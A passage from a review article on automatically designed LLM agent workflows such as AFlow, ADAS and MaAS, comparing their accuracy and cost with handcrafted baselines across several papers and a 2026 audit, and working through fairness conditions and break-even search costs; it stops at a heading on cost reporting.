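| ADAS's Dynamic Memory agent, ARC | Claude Haiku | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6% |
| | Claude Sonnet | 25.3 | 23.0 | 31% |
| MaAS, MATH subset | Llama-3.1-70B | 31.9 | 11.0 | 16% |
| | Qwen-2.5-72B | 63.8 | 5.6 | 15% |
| FlowSteer (trained with GPT-OSS-120B), 12 datasets | Qwen3.5-9B | 60.6 | 16.3 | 41% |
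| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 | 8.9 | 41% |
| AFlow (found with GPT-4o-mini), HumanEval | DeepSeek-V2.5 | 88.6 | 5.3 | 46% |
| | GPT-4o | 93.9 | 2.3 | 38% |

(The baseline is chain of thought for ARC and a plain call or the bare model for the rest.)

On ARC the gain grew more than fourfold with the stronger model. A design that refines and combines drafts needs some that are nearly correct, and Claude Haiku probably produced too few. In the other three tests the stronger model gained about half as many points or fewer, mainly because it had fewer failures to fix. The share of failures removed barely changed for MaAS, and for FlowSteer it was between 34% and 42% on all six targets. AFlow's share fell from 46% to 38%, but this is the difference between fixing seven of 15 problems and three of eight, which could easily be due to chance.

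If a design removes about 40% of any model's failures, it adds about 16 points to a model that scores 60% and less than one point to a model that scores 98%. Leading models of late 2026 score near the maximum on most of the benchmarks used in workflow searches, so a small gain there wouldn't mean that the design had stopped working.

The 40% also probably would not hold for the strongest models. Reasoning models already check and revise their work before they answer, which is much of what these operators do. In the 2026 re-test, even designs searched natively with GPT-5 mostly failed to beat five samples and a vote, so there was little gain to transfer. The FlowSteer results don't contradict this, because the FlowSteer grid compares the designers only with the bare models. Claude Opus 4.5 gained at least 8.9 points from every designer, but it is unknown how many of those points five samples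 and a vote would also have added.

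## What makes a comparison with handcrafted designs fair

Papers on automated design usually report a table in which the automated design scores higher than the handcrafted ones, and conclude that the search found a better design. That conclusion follows only if four conditions hold.

1. All designs ran with the same backbone, tools and settings.
2. All designs could spend the same budget per question.
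3. Someone tuned the handcrafted designs about as carefully as the search tuned its own.
4. The handcrafted designs in the table include a strong one.

Each condition rules out a different explanation of the gap. If the third fails, for example, the gap may come only from a well-worded prompt, which a person could have added to a plain model call.

### The same method in four papers

If every paper met the conditions for a fair comparison, a method would score about the same whichever team ran it. *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran several familiar methods on GPT-4o-mini as baselines for a new system, so results from four papers can now be compared.

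| Method and benchmark | Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024 | Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025 | Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow, HumanEval | 94.7 | 90.93 | 90.1 | 86.6 | 8.1 |
| ADAS, MBPP | 53.4 | 68.13 | – | 77.8 | 24.4 |
| Self-consistency, MATH subset | 50.4 | 47.91 | 37.7 | 63.5 | 25.8 |
| Chain of thought, MATH subset | 48.8 | 46.40 | 50.9 | 62.7 | 16.3 |
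| Plain call, MATH subset | 48.6 | 46.29 | 51.3 | 48.6 | 5.0 |

The plain call's MATH score hardly varies across the four papers, but self-consistency scores range from 37.7 to 63.5. The 37.7 probably comes from a voting step that lost the boxed answer. The 63.5, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, must have another cause, because chain of thought scores just as high in their paper. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step added 14.1 points on MATH and 13.0 on GSM8K in their tests, but changed these scores by less than half a point in the other three papers. Their plain call probably asked for the answer alone, and their grader may have accepted more answer formats. They also used the complete HumanEval and MBPP test sets, whereas the other teams set aside a fifth of the problems for the search.

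A reader therefore can't compare absolute scores between papers. The leads within each paper vary less from paper to paper. This table shows how many points AFlow scored above five-sample self-consistency in the same paper.

| Source | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024 | 3.1 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
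| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | 0.3 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 17.9 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 5.1 |

AFlow leads in all sixteen cells, and only the 17.9 looks wrong. The last three rows come from papers proposing rival methods, whose teams had no reason to favor AFlow, so this is good evidence that a searched workflow can beat a vote over five samples on GPT-4o-mini. The sixteen results may not all be independent. The first two papers report the same MBPP scores, to one decimal, for the plain call, chain of thought and self-consistency, so the later one may have reused the earlier numbers. Part of AFlow's lead on MBPP comes from running a test case before submission.

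The results for ADAS are less stable. It scored below self-consistency on all four benchmarks in the first two papers, by up to 20 points, but above it on three of the four in the *AgentFactory* tests. Its score of 53.4 on MBPP is especially odd because an ADAS search starts from an archive of handcrafted designs, including chain of thought, which scored 71.8 in the same table. A search that returned the best entry in its archive should rarely end up 18 points below a design it started with. A fault in that run, such as output that the grader couldn't parse, seems more likely than a weak search.

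### Same model, tools and settings

Some of the spread comes from the optimizer model. Zhang, Niu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead of a Claude model to propose AFlow's workflows, to keep conditions the same for all methods. On MATH, AFlow scored 56.2 and 55.6 in the two runs with a Claude optimizer and 51.3 in the run with GPT-4o-mini.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured this effect in their own system by changing only the optimizer and keeping Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as the model to improve. The average score over eight benchmarks was 60.1 with GPT-4o-mini as optimizer and 70.2 with GPT-4o. The paper prints averages of 58.0 and 68.7, which do not match its eight scores, but the gap is about ten points either way. A weak optimizer can therefore remove most of the gain from a search. Optimizer strength doesn't explain the HumanEval result, though, where the AFlow run with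 Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than the one with GPT-4o-mini.

Which set-up is fairer depends on the question. The optimizer is part of the search method, so replacing it tests a weaker version of AFlow. But if a strong model may write prompts for the automated design, the handcrafted designs should get the same help. None of these papers let Claude rewrite the prompt for the plain call.

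Temperature is a subtler problem because self-consistency needs samples that differ. At temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a vote over five answers costs five times as much as a single answer and can correct very little. Xu and colleagues set temperature 0 for all methods. AFlow used 0 for GPT-4o-mini and mentioned no exception for self-consistency, while Zhang, Niu and colleagues used a temperature of 1.

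Voting improved on chain of thought at least as much in the AFlow paper, where the stated temperature was 0, as in the MaAS paper, where it was 1. The gain on MATH was 1.6 points in the AFlow paper and 1.5 in the MaAS paper, and the gain on HumanEval was 3.0 points and 0.5. Five identical answers can't produce a gain, so the AFlow samples must have varied, either because the baseline used a higher temperature than the stated one or because the model's interface is not fully deterministic. The AFlow baseline was therefore probably not severely weakened. The baseline in Xu and colleagues' tests is harder to defend, since voting there lowered the HumanEval score by half a point and the MATH score by 13 points.

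*AgentFactory* deliberately breaks the same-model condition. In up to 20 iterations, an optimizer model plans a system, fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on data it selects, and writes the workflow code. When GPT-4o-mini was the main backbone, the system could also use the fine-tuned Llama, while every baseline had one frozen model. The fine-tuning data included the training splits of the evaluation benchmarks.

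The largest leads over the best baseline are on FinEval, a Chinese test of financial knowledge (78.2 against 67.3), and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions (86.8 against 79.3). Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that four rounds of workflow changes raised FinEval accuracy from 62.3 to 66.7. Fine-tuning on financial data then raised it to 72.5, and adding mathematical training data raised it to 74.6. Most of the FinEval gain therefore came from changing the model. Fine-tuning is a reasonable way to build a better system, but the lead over AFlow is not evidence of a better workflow. Comparing against a plain call to the same fine-tuned model would separate the two effects, but the team tested this baseline with Llama alone.

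### Equal budget

An agent system that makes more model calls than its baseline has more chances to get the answer right. In Xu and colleagues' tests, AFlow's workflows cost 1.9 times as much to run as five-sample self-consistency on HumanEval, 2.2 times on MBPP and 1.5 times on MATH, but slightly less than self-consistency on GSM8K. Self-consistency would need about nine or ten samples to match AFlow's budget on HumanEval.

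Extra samples would probably not close the gap. On a problem that the backbone solves 60% of the time, going from five samples to nine raises the vote's worst-case chance of success only from 0.68 to 0.73. On problems it solves 40% of the time, more votes can lower the chance of success. Doubling the budget adds a few points at most, and only on problems of medium difficulty for the backbone. Adjusting for budget matters more when a system costs ten times as much as the baseline.

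OneFlow, Xu and colleagues' own method, passes this test. Its workflows scored higher than self-consistency on all six benchmarks and cost 23% to 53% as much, so a larger budget can't explain the lead.

The evidence is less favourable to agent teams on questions that require combining several facts. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same allowance of thinking tokens, the tokens a reasoning model uses before it answers, and found that the single agents did better. Jwalapuram and colleagues cite this work for the argument that extra computation, rather than coordination, explains many reported gains. The study bears only indirectly on comparisons between automated and handcrafted designs, because it compares one agent with several. It is still a reason to count tokens instead of calls, since one call to a reasoning model can use more tokens than a whole workflow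 on GPT-4o-mini.

### Equal tuning

AFlow's optimizer uses logs of right and wrong answers for up to 20 rounds, while the handcrafted designs it is compared with usually run once with a standard prompt. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategist*, give the handcrafted designs a better chance. They ran 18 baseline methods, from direct prompting to multi-agent debate, on three sizes of the small open model Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, for 108 combinations per benchmark. As a sensible user would, they picked the combination with the highest accuracy on the training split, then scored it on 200 separate test questions.

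In the automated search, GPT-6 writes strategies as code, tests them and stores them in a library that later searches can reuse. Over 30 benchmarks, the searched strategies averaged 74.7% accuracy and the selected baselines 74.0%. If all the test questions are treated as independent, the margin from chance alone is about 1.6 points either way, so the 0.7-point gap could be due to chance. The searched strategies cost 39% less to run.

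Lu and colleagues count 24 wins out of 30, where a win means being more than 2 points more accurate or more than 2% cheaper, without being worse on the other measure. On GSM8K and several other benchmarks near the ceiling, the searched strategy matched the baseline's accuracy at a much lower cost. Accuracy also improved on some benchmarks, such as the reading test SQuAD v2, where it rose from 73.2 to 79.1 at about a quarter of the cost. On MedQA and the AIME contest, the searched strategies were 4 to 5 points less accurate.

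The cost saving is also somewhat overstated. Lu and colleagues chose the baseline for accuracy alone, while the search optimised both accuracy and cost. The baseline could therefore be an expensive combination that beat a cheap one by half a point on the training split. In a separate experiment on reusing strategies for new benchmarks, the team preferred a cheaper candidate if it was within 2 points of the best. Applying the same rule to the 108 baseline combinations would have made the handcrafted baseline cheaper, though it is unclear by how much.

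### A strong human design

Self-consistency is the standard baseline, but it isn't always the best handcrafted design. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also ran three rounds of Reflexion, in which a model writes down what went wrong with an attempt and then tries again. Averaged over eight benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, self-consistency scored 75.2, Reflexion 77.9 and AFlow 78.9. ADAS scored 77.2, below Reflexion. Without Reflexion, the best handcrafted design in the table would have been chain of thought, at 75.3, and AFlow's lead would have been 3.6 points instead of 1.0.

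A baseline can also be weak because it is broken. Lu and colleagues moved their strategies from Qwen3 to GPT-5 without changes and compared them with the strongest baseline, also rerun on GPT-5. They report a relative accuracy gain of 189% on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the baseline must have scored below 35%, which is implausibly low for GPT-5. The likely cause is a failure to extract answers from the model's output. When a gain is this large, evaluators should check the baseline's raw output before crediting the new design.

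In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the fourth condition further than the workflow papers do. They study agents that design machine-learning methods, such as image classifiers and forecasting models, rather than agent workflows. They compiled a leaderboard of published human methods for each of six tasks, with 327 entries in total, and used the best method on each as the baseline. Six coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT 5.5, worked on each task twice, once with access to the human papers and code and once without. Each run had up to 24 hours on one graphics card and could submit ten solutions.

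In 10 of the 72 runs, the agent matched or beat the best human result. Eight of these were on a single task, classifying emotions in short texts, and no agent matched the best human result on three of the six tasks. On a benchmark for predicting missing links in a graph, the best agent scored 15% below the human record. The agents had an advantage because they received a score on the evaluation data after each submission, and the table gives the best of up to ten submissions.

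Yang and colleagues then broke every method down into modules. They could describe 96.8% of the agents' methods entirely with the modules and options of the human design space, and nearly half matched an existing human method exactly. Workflow searches start from operators that people wrote, so a similar result there would not be surprising, but this study doesn't test it. Its main lesson for workflow papers is that the choice of baseline matters, because beating the best of dozens of published methods is much harder than beating chain of thought with a standard prompt.

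### The 2026 audit

Jwalapuram and colleagues ran the largest direct test of automated designs against five-sample self-consistency. They chose six systems: ADAS, AFlow, MaAS and three others. MAS-Zero has a model propose and revise a new design for every question, with no search split, and a verifier picks the final answer. MAS-Orchestra uses a trained model to delegate each question to chain of thought, self-consistency, Reflexion or debate. DyLAN ranks the members of a team of agents and keeps the best ones between rounds. (Zhang, Niu and colleagues list DyLAN as handcrafted, so even the boundary between the two groups varies between papers.)

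The backbones were GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA; the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam; SWE-bench Lite, which consists of repair tasks in real software projects; and BrowseComp-Plus. Results are averages of three runs, except those for Gemini, which come from one run because of the cost.

The table shows the results for GPT-5. Each cell gives the accuracy and, in brackets, the total cost in dollars, including any search.

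| System | GPQA-Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | SWE-bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 87.1 (7) | 29.9 (34) | 43.9 (15) | 83.3 (13) |
| Self-consistency | 87.4 (46) | 33.9 (116) | 57.1 (286) | 83.9 (67) |
| DyLAN | 82.3 (38) | 35.5 (115) | 56.0 (227) | 76.2 (46) |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8 (637) | 38.2 (1,288) | 45.5 (998) | 71.6 (1,370) |
| ADAS | 85.2 (832) | 34.6 (847) | 27.2 (125) | 67.6 (650) |
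| AFlow | 84.1 (275) | 32.7 (785) | 39.1 (998) | 75.8 (190) |
| MaAS | 87.0 (39) | 35.3 (221) | 32.7 (95) | 81.6 (126) |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5 (42) | 37.6 (147) | 41.8 (84) | 77.9 (87) |

The automated systems scored below self-consistency in 19 of 24 comparisons. The gaps were mostly small on GPQA-Diamond, but five of the six systems trailed by more than 11 points on SWE-bench Lite. The often-quoted tenfold cost applies mainly to MAS-Zero, ADAS and AFlow. DyLAN, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra cost less than self-consistency on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-4o as the backbone, ADAS, AFlow and MaAS scored below self-consistency on all four benchmarks.

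The main exception is the mathematics from Humanity's Last Exam. With GPT-5, five of the six systems beat self-consistency there. MAS-Zero had the largest lead, 4.3 points, but cost 11 times as much as self-consistency. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best automated system scored 34.5 and self-consistency scored 26.2. Jwalapuram and colleagues infer that a complex design helps only when the backbone is already capable enough to use it. This is plausible, but the evidence is modest. MAS-Zero's lead is about seven problems out of 168. The Gemini lead is 14 problems in a single run, which is still within the usual 95% margin for two independent scores. Self-consistency might also have scored higher with 11 times the budget.

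The full results contain another exception, on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS-120B, DyLAN scored 75.7 against 71.5 for self-consistency, at half the cost. With Gemini, it scored 87.3 against 83.1, at two-thirds of the cost. Automated systems usually underperformed, but the abstract's claim that they "consistently underperform" is too strong.

The four conditions apply to the audit as well. The comparison favours the automated systems on budget, as they mostly had larger budgets and still lost, but it is less favourable to them on tools and tuning. AFlow had only three operators, for free-form prompts, chain of thought and voting. It lacked the operators for running programs and tests that had produced its best results on MBPP and MATH, which may be one reason why half of its final workflows were three samples and a vote. MaAS had a programming operator only on the mathematics benchmark, where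 it beat self-consistency with GPT-5. MAS-Zero and MAS-Orchestra also won there without one, so tools don't fully explain the results. ADAS ran 30 rounds by default but only 5 to 15 on three of the benchmarks with GPT-5.

The baseline scores are also biased slightly upward, because Jwalapuram and colleagues report the best chain-of-thought and self-consistency scores they observed across the entries for the different systems. If those entries vary by about one point, as the GPT-5 runs do on GPQA-Diamond, the best of six would be about 1.3 points above average. MaAS and MAS-Zero trail by less than that on GPQA-Diamond, so those results are best described as ties. The bias is too small to explain the gaps on SWE-bench Lite or most of those on BrowseComp-Plus.

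AFlow scored 0.00 on SWE-bench Lite with Gemini after spending $434. Like the ADAS score of 53.4 on MBPP, this more likely reflects a failure to produce output in the required format than the quality of the design.

### A task built for teams of agents

The audit's benchmarks may not suit multi-agent systems, so Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote a task that does. A program generates its 588 test problems from real stock prices. Each problem gives the daily prices of several companies over 30 days and a list of trades by two to six investors. Every investor also has one open position in the same stock, meaning shares bought but not yet sold, or sold but not yet bought. The question is which investor could have reached a given profit target first, or last.

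In one problem, George's finished trades have earned $957.00 and he needs a total profit of 1%, or $526.27. He has sold 64 Nvidia shares at $184.84 but still has to buy them, and he can lose about $430 on them. The cost of these shares also counts towards the total on which the 1% is calculated, so he can pay at most $189.67 per share. The system then has to find the first date on which the price was low enough, repeat the calculation for the other investors and compare the dates. Each investor's calculation is independent, so several agents could work in parallel, each with only the prices it needs.

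The team built an expert system for this task. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors and targets. For each investor, an extractor agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a calculator agent then works out the required price. Ordinary Python code runs these chains in parallel and compares the resulting dates.

With GPT-5, the expert system solved 96.5% of the problems for $555, and self-consistency solved 57.0% for $478. With GPT-OSS-120B, they solved 36.1% and 26.1%, and the expert system cost about a third as much. With GPT-4o, the expert system scored almost the same as self-consistency (22.6% against 22.1%) because the model kept making errors in retrieval and arithmetic. Among the automated systems on GPT-5, MAS-Orchestra beat self-consistency by 6.0 points at 1.9 times the cost, and DyLAN beat it by 4.3 points at 2.5 times the cost. ADAS scored only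 20.2%.

The result is strong evidence that a good multi-agent design improves performance on this task and that these searches did not find one. Jwalapuram and colleagues connect it with *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), in which Kim and colleagues relate the performance of agent systems to the number of agents, how they coordinate, the model's ability and the properties of the task. Jwalapuram and colleagues interpret both studies as finding that coordination helps when a design exploits parallel sub-problems or keeps irrelevant material out of each agent's context.

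The comparison is weaker evidence that people design better systems than searches do. The people who built the expert system also wrote the program that generates the problems, so they knew every solution step in advance. The searches had 16 example problems, and the ADAS search with GPT-5 ran for only 10 rounds. This breaks the equal-tuning condition in favour of the human designers. A fairer version would give the task to designers who had seen only the same 16 examples, and record how long they took.

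### Why another re-run favours automated design

Xu and colleagues got a more positive result five months before the audit. They tested AFlow and their own OneFlow on the six benchmarks from the AFlow paper, with GPT-4o-mini as executor and Claude Sonnet 4 as designer. The next table compares both with the best of four handcrafted designs (plain call, chain of thought, self-consistency and MultiPersona) on each benchmark.

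| | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH subset | HotpotQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best handcrafted design | 90.3 | 73.3 | 92.6 | 51.3 | 71.2 | 79.4 |
| AFlow | 90.1 | 78.8 | 93.6 | 55.6 | 72.1 | 83.1 |
| OneFlow | 91.6 | 81.1 | 93.0 | 53.4 | 73.5 | 81.1 |

AFlow beats the best handcrafted design on five of the six benchmarks, and OneFlow does so on all six. Choosing the best handcrafted design separately for each benchmark favours the handcrafted side, and it also avoids the faulty 37.7 for self-consistency on MATH. Most of the leads are too small to be convincing individually. OneFlow's 7.8-point lead on MBPP is large enough, but its lead on HumanEval amounts to about two problems. Still, eleven of the twelve comparisons favour the automatically designed systems, which is hard to dismiss.

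Xu and colleagues also tested ten kinds of multiple-choice question about online shopping, such as judging the sentiment of a product review. They chose these ten because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below 80% on them. OneFlow beat self-consistency on nine of the ten, by 5.7 points on average across all ten, and cost less on every one. This may be the cleanest result in favour of automated design, because there are no test cases to leak. Prompt tuning is still a possible explanation, though. OneFlow's designer model saw wrong answers alongside the correct ones, so it could learn the conventions of the answer key, such as what counts as a "helpful" review, and put them into the prompts. The comparison doesn't include a single call with an equally well-tuned prompt.

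The two studies don't contradict each other, because they share no combination of backbone and benchmark.

| | Xu and colleagues | Jwalapuram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main backbone | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Tasks | short programs, school and contest mathematics, reading | expert science and mathematics, software repair, document search |
| Search problems | a fifth of each dataset, for example 33 on HumanEval | 32 per benchmark |
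| Code execution in searched workflows | available | mostly missing for AFlow and MaAS |
| Self-consistency | temperature 0 | best observed score |

Backbone strength can't be the only reason the results differ, although stronger models do leave less for a workflow to fix. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini belong to the same 2024 generation, and AFlow's workflows beat self-consistency on HumanEval with both, yet in the audit AFlow lost on all four benchmarks with GPT-4o. The tasks and the operators must matter too. On short programs, a workflow can detect errors by running its draft, which a vote can't do. GPQA-Diamond offers no such signal. SWE-bench Lite does, but the audit's version of AFlow had no operator for running tests. Repeating the SWE-bench Lite comparison with that operator restored and an ordinary coding agent among the baselines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the audit's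 setup there.

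## What the search and the finished system cost

An automated design costs money once for the search and then again for every query it answers. The search cost matters most to someone with a few hundred queries, and the running cost to someone with a million.

### The break-even number of queries

Suppose a search costs *S*, the new design costs *c*<sub>new</sub> per query and the design it replaces costs *c*<sub>old</sub>. After *N* queries, the new design has cost *c*<sub>new</sub> + *S*/*N* per query on average. (*AtlasNav* (2026), a paper on searching document collections, uses the same formula to spread out the cost of preparing a collection.) The search has paid for itself when the savings add up to *S*, which happens after

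$$N^* = \frac{S}{c_{\text{old}} - c_{\text{new}}}$$

queries. If the new design costs more per query than the old one, there is no such point.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues report the search cost and the running cost for the MATH subset, with GPT-4o-mini as the backbone. The running costs cover the 486 test problems. The last column shows the formula's result when debate is the design being replaced.

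| Method | Search | Running | Accuracy | Break-even against debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | none | $6.76 | 48.54 | – |
| MacNet | none | $2.35 | 45.18 | cheaper from the first query |
| DyLAN | $13.01 | $2.89 | 48.63 | 1,630 queries |
| GPTSwarm | $7.02 | $0.93 | 47.88 | 590 queries |
| AFlow | $22.50 | $1.66 | 51.28 | 2,140 queries |
| MaAS | $3.38 | $0.42 | 51.82 | 260 queries |

AFlow's search costs $22.50. The finished workflow saves $5.10 over 486 problems, or about 1.05 cents per query, so it takes about 2,140 queries to recover the cost of the search. The search costs as much as running the finished workflow on 6,600 problems, because AFlow tests up to 20 candidates five times each on the 119 search problems.

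At GPT-4o-mini's list price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, the token counts in the table match the dollar amounts for every method except MaAS. MaAS's tokens would cost $1.89 for the search and $0.71 for the test run, including $0.51 for the test run's output tokens. With these amounts, MaAS breaks even after about 150 queries, but its running cost is 43% of AFlow's instead of 25%.

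Debate is also easy to beat on cost, because in these tests it used five agents and up to two rounds, making it the most expensive method to run. The table has no row for self-consistency, but Xu and colleagues measured $1.56 for five samples and a vote on the same number of MATH problems with the same model. Against that baseline, MaAS would need about 1,440 queries to break even, and AFlow never would, because it costs more to run, at $1.66.

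Some methods have little or no one-off search. *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026) describes a system in which a small local model designs a new harness for every query in about 0.8 seconds on one graphics card. Running a single multi-agent harness on GAIA uses roughly one to eight million tokens, so designing it takes negligible compute by comparison. Any training of the local model is still a one-off.

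### The price of one more correct answer

When a design is more accurate but costs more per query, the useful figure is the extra cost per additional correct answer. Xu and colleagues' cost table allows this calculation for AFlow and five-sample self-consistency. The costs cover the whole test split, with GPT-4o-mini as the executor, and exclude the search.

| | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH subset |
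|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | $0.103 | $0.177 | $1.265 | $1.561 |
| AFlow | $0.198 | $0.393 | $1.134 | $2.343 |
| OneFlow | $0.026 | $0.070 | $0.623 | $0.819 |
| AFlow's extra correct answers over self-consistency | 0.4 | 24 | 11 | 87 |
| Price of each | 24 cents | 0.9 cents | none, AFlow is cheaper | 0.9 cents |

On MBPP, the price is low and the gain is large enough to trust. On HumanEval, AFlow leads by less than half a problem, so the true gain could as easily be zero, and the 24-cent price is unreliable.

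The MATH price is misleading because it is based on the suspect self-consistency score of 37.7. MultiPersona scored 50.9 for $0.33. AFlow gets 23 more answers right than MultiPersona for $2.01 more, or 8.8 cents per extra correct answer. That is about 18 times the average cost of an AFlow answer on MATH, which is half a cent.

Search costs raise the price of each additional correct answer, especially when the system handles few queries. Xu and colleagues don't report their search costs. If their searches cost $22.50, as in the MaAS tests, each additional correct answer would cost $1.07 over 486 queries and 14 cents over 10,000.

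### Plotting accuracy against cost

Papers often present these trade-offs as a scatter plot, with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier, and a buyer who cares only about these two measures should choose from it.

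Zhang, Xiang and colleagues published the numbers behind their plot for HumanEval. These are the points for GPT-4o-mini:

| Design | Cost for 131 problems | pass@1 | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain call | $0.022 | 87.0 | yes |
| Chain of thought | $0.028 | 88.6 | yes |
| AFlow | $0.051 | 94.7 | yes |
| Self-refinement | $0.123 | 87.8 | no |
| Self-consistency | $0.179 | 91.6 | no |
| MedPrompt | $0.220 | 91.6 | no |
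| Debate | $0.228 | 89.3 | no |

AFlow dominates the four designs below it. Adding other models to the plot changes the frontier, because DeepSeek-V2.5 with its own AFlow workflow solves the same 124 problems for $0.038. GPT-4o with an AFlow workflow is the most accurate point, at 96.2. It solves two more problems for an extra $0.97, or about 48 cents per additional problem.

The abstract's best-known cost claim, that AFlow lets smaller models outperform GPT-4o at 4.55% of its cost, comes from the same data. At that price, DeepSeek-V2.5 solves 123 problems, the same number as a plain call to GPT-4o. The two workflows that beat GPT-4o solve one more problem each and cost 5.9% and 8.1% as much.

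None of these points includes the cost of the search. A rough estimate for the GPT-4o-mini workflow is 20 rounds of five runs on 33 problems, or 3,300 runs. If the candidates cost about as much per run as the winner, the search cost $1.29, not counting the optimizer. The savings over self-consistency would cover that after about 1,300 queries.

Self-consistency cost 3.5 times as much as AFlow here, but only about half as much in Xu and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark. AFlow chooses workflows by score alone, so the cost of the one it selects is partly a matter of chance. OneFlow's search also takes cost into account, and its reviewer prompt discourages workflows with more than five calls per problem. With GPT-4o-mini, OneFlow was cheaper than AFlow on all six benchmarks, but with Claude 3.5 Haiku as executor it cost more on HumanEval ($0.25 against $0.20) and MATH ($4.33 against $3.55).

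A single point per method can also hide a cheaper version of that method. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) varies the number of samples, agents and rounds, up to about 20 times the compute of one chain-of-thought call. Self-consistency peaked at 68.7% with ten samples, debate at 70.0% with four agents and two rounds, and a mixture of five different models at 71.4%. Debate was more efficient than self-consistency when it had more agents than rounds. A fair plot would therefore show a curve for each baseline. (The mixture also benefits from having several models, which the other two methods lack.)

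### A break-even study of ADAS

In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested whether ADAS-style searches are worth their cost. They ran each search for 30 rounds, starting with seven handcrafted designs and using the models from the original ADAS paper, and repeated it three times. They used 128 search questions and 200 test questions from each of MGSM, DROP and MMLU, and 32 search questions and 160 test questions from GPQA.

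The study compared three rules for which earlier agents to show the optimizer: all of them, as in ADAS; only the seven handcrafted ones; or the seven best so far. Showing all of them gave the lowest average test score, 52.2, against 55.9 for the handcrafted seven and 55.2 for the best seven. It also cost the most, because the prompt grew with every round. The best handcrafted design averaged 49.0.

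Their break-even point takes accuracy into account. It is the number of questions after which the searched agent, including its design cost, has a lower cost per correct answer than the best handcrafted design. With accuracies *a*<sub>new</sub> and *a*<sub>old</sub>, this gives

$$N^* = \frac{S}{c_{\text{old}}\,\dfrac{a_{\text{new}}}{a_{\text{old}}} - c_{\text{new}}}$$

Of the twelve combinations of dataset and rule, only two ever broke even: DROP and MMLU, with the optimizer seeing only the handcrafted designs. Both needed about 15,000 questions. (Applied to the MATH table above, this formula changes the results little, to about 2,000 queries for AFlow and 240 for MaAS.)

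MGSM is the surprising failure, because accuracy there rose from 38.4 to 51.8 with the same rule. That gain lowers the cost per correct answer unless the new agents cost at least 35% more per question, so they must have cost at least that much more.

This measure puts accurate but expensive agents at a disadvantage because it assumes the cheaper design can make up for its errors by attempting more questions. That is realistic only if the user has many questions and can recognise a correct answer. El and colleagues say that their analysis best suits areas with strong verifiers. For someone with a fixed set of 1,000 MGSM questions, the searched agent solves about 134 more, and the price of each additional correct answer is the better guide. The study covers only ADAS-style searches with models that are now old, so the 15,000 figure does not apply generally.

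### Tokens, cached prompts and falling prices

Systems can rank differently by token count and by dollar cost because output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. In the MaAS table, MacNet used 9.6 million tokens on the test problems and cost $2.35, while DyLAN used 9.4 million but cost $2.89 because it used more output tokens and fewer input tokens.

Caching widens the difference. When a call begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored computation and charge less for that part. *SelfSearch* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists these prices per million tokens:

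| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 |

If one design reads 100,000 tokens per query on GPT-5.6 Luna, 90% of them cached, and another reads 40,000 tokens, none of them cached, the first costs 0.38 cents for input and the second costs 0.80 cents. The first is cheaper even though it reads 2.5 times as many tokens.

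In *From Intent to Improvement* (2026), the gap between systems was much larger in tokens than in dollars. The paper's system for finding training datasets used 12.3 million tokens on 200 queries and cost $19.86. Two general coding agents with the same backbone model used 111.4 million and 280.9 million tokens, about 9 and 23 times as many, but cost $48.78 and $112.40, about 2.5 and 5.7 times as much.

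Xu and colleagues argue that a single model can run a whole workflow in one conversation and so reuse its cache at every step. They estimate that this lowers AFlow's cost on GSM8K from $1.134 to $0.697. But they counted each message in the final conversation once, as if rereading it were free, and no provider billed them the lower amount. When they measured speed on Qwen-3 8B, AFlow's time per problem fell only from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds, and OneFlow's rose slightly.

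Every dollar figure in these tables goes out of date as prices fall. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, has the same input and output prices as GPT-4o-mini had in 2024. A price cut before the search doesn't change the number of queries needed to break even, because the search cost and the savings shrink in proportion, while a cut after the search raises that number because only the savings shrink. For a user with 1,000 queries a year who replaces debate with AFlow's MATH workflow, the $22.50 search pays off in just over two years at constant prices. If prices halve every year, the workflow saves $10.49 in the first year and half as much each year after that. The total savings never exceed $21, so the search never pays off.

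### What a cost report should contain

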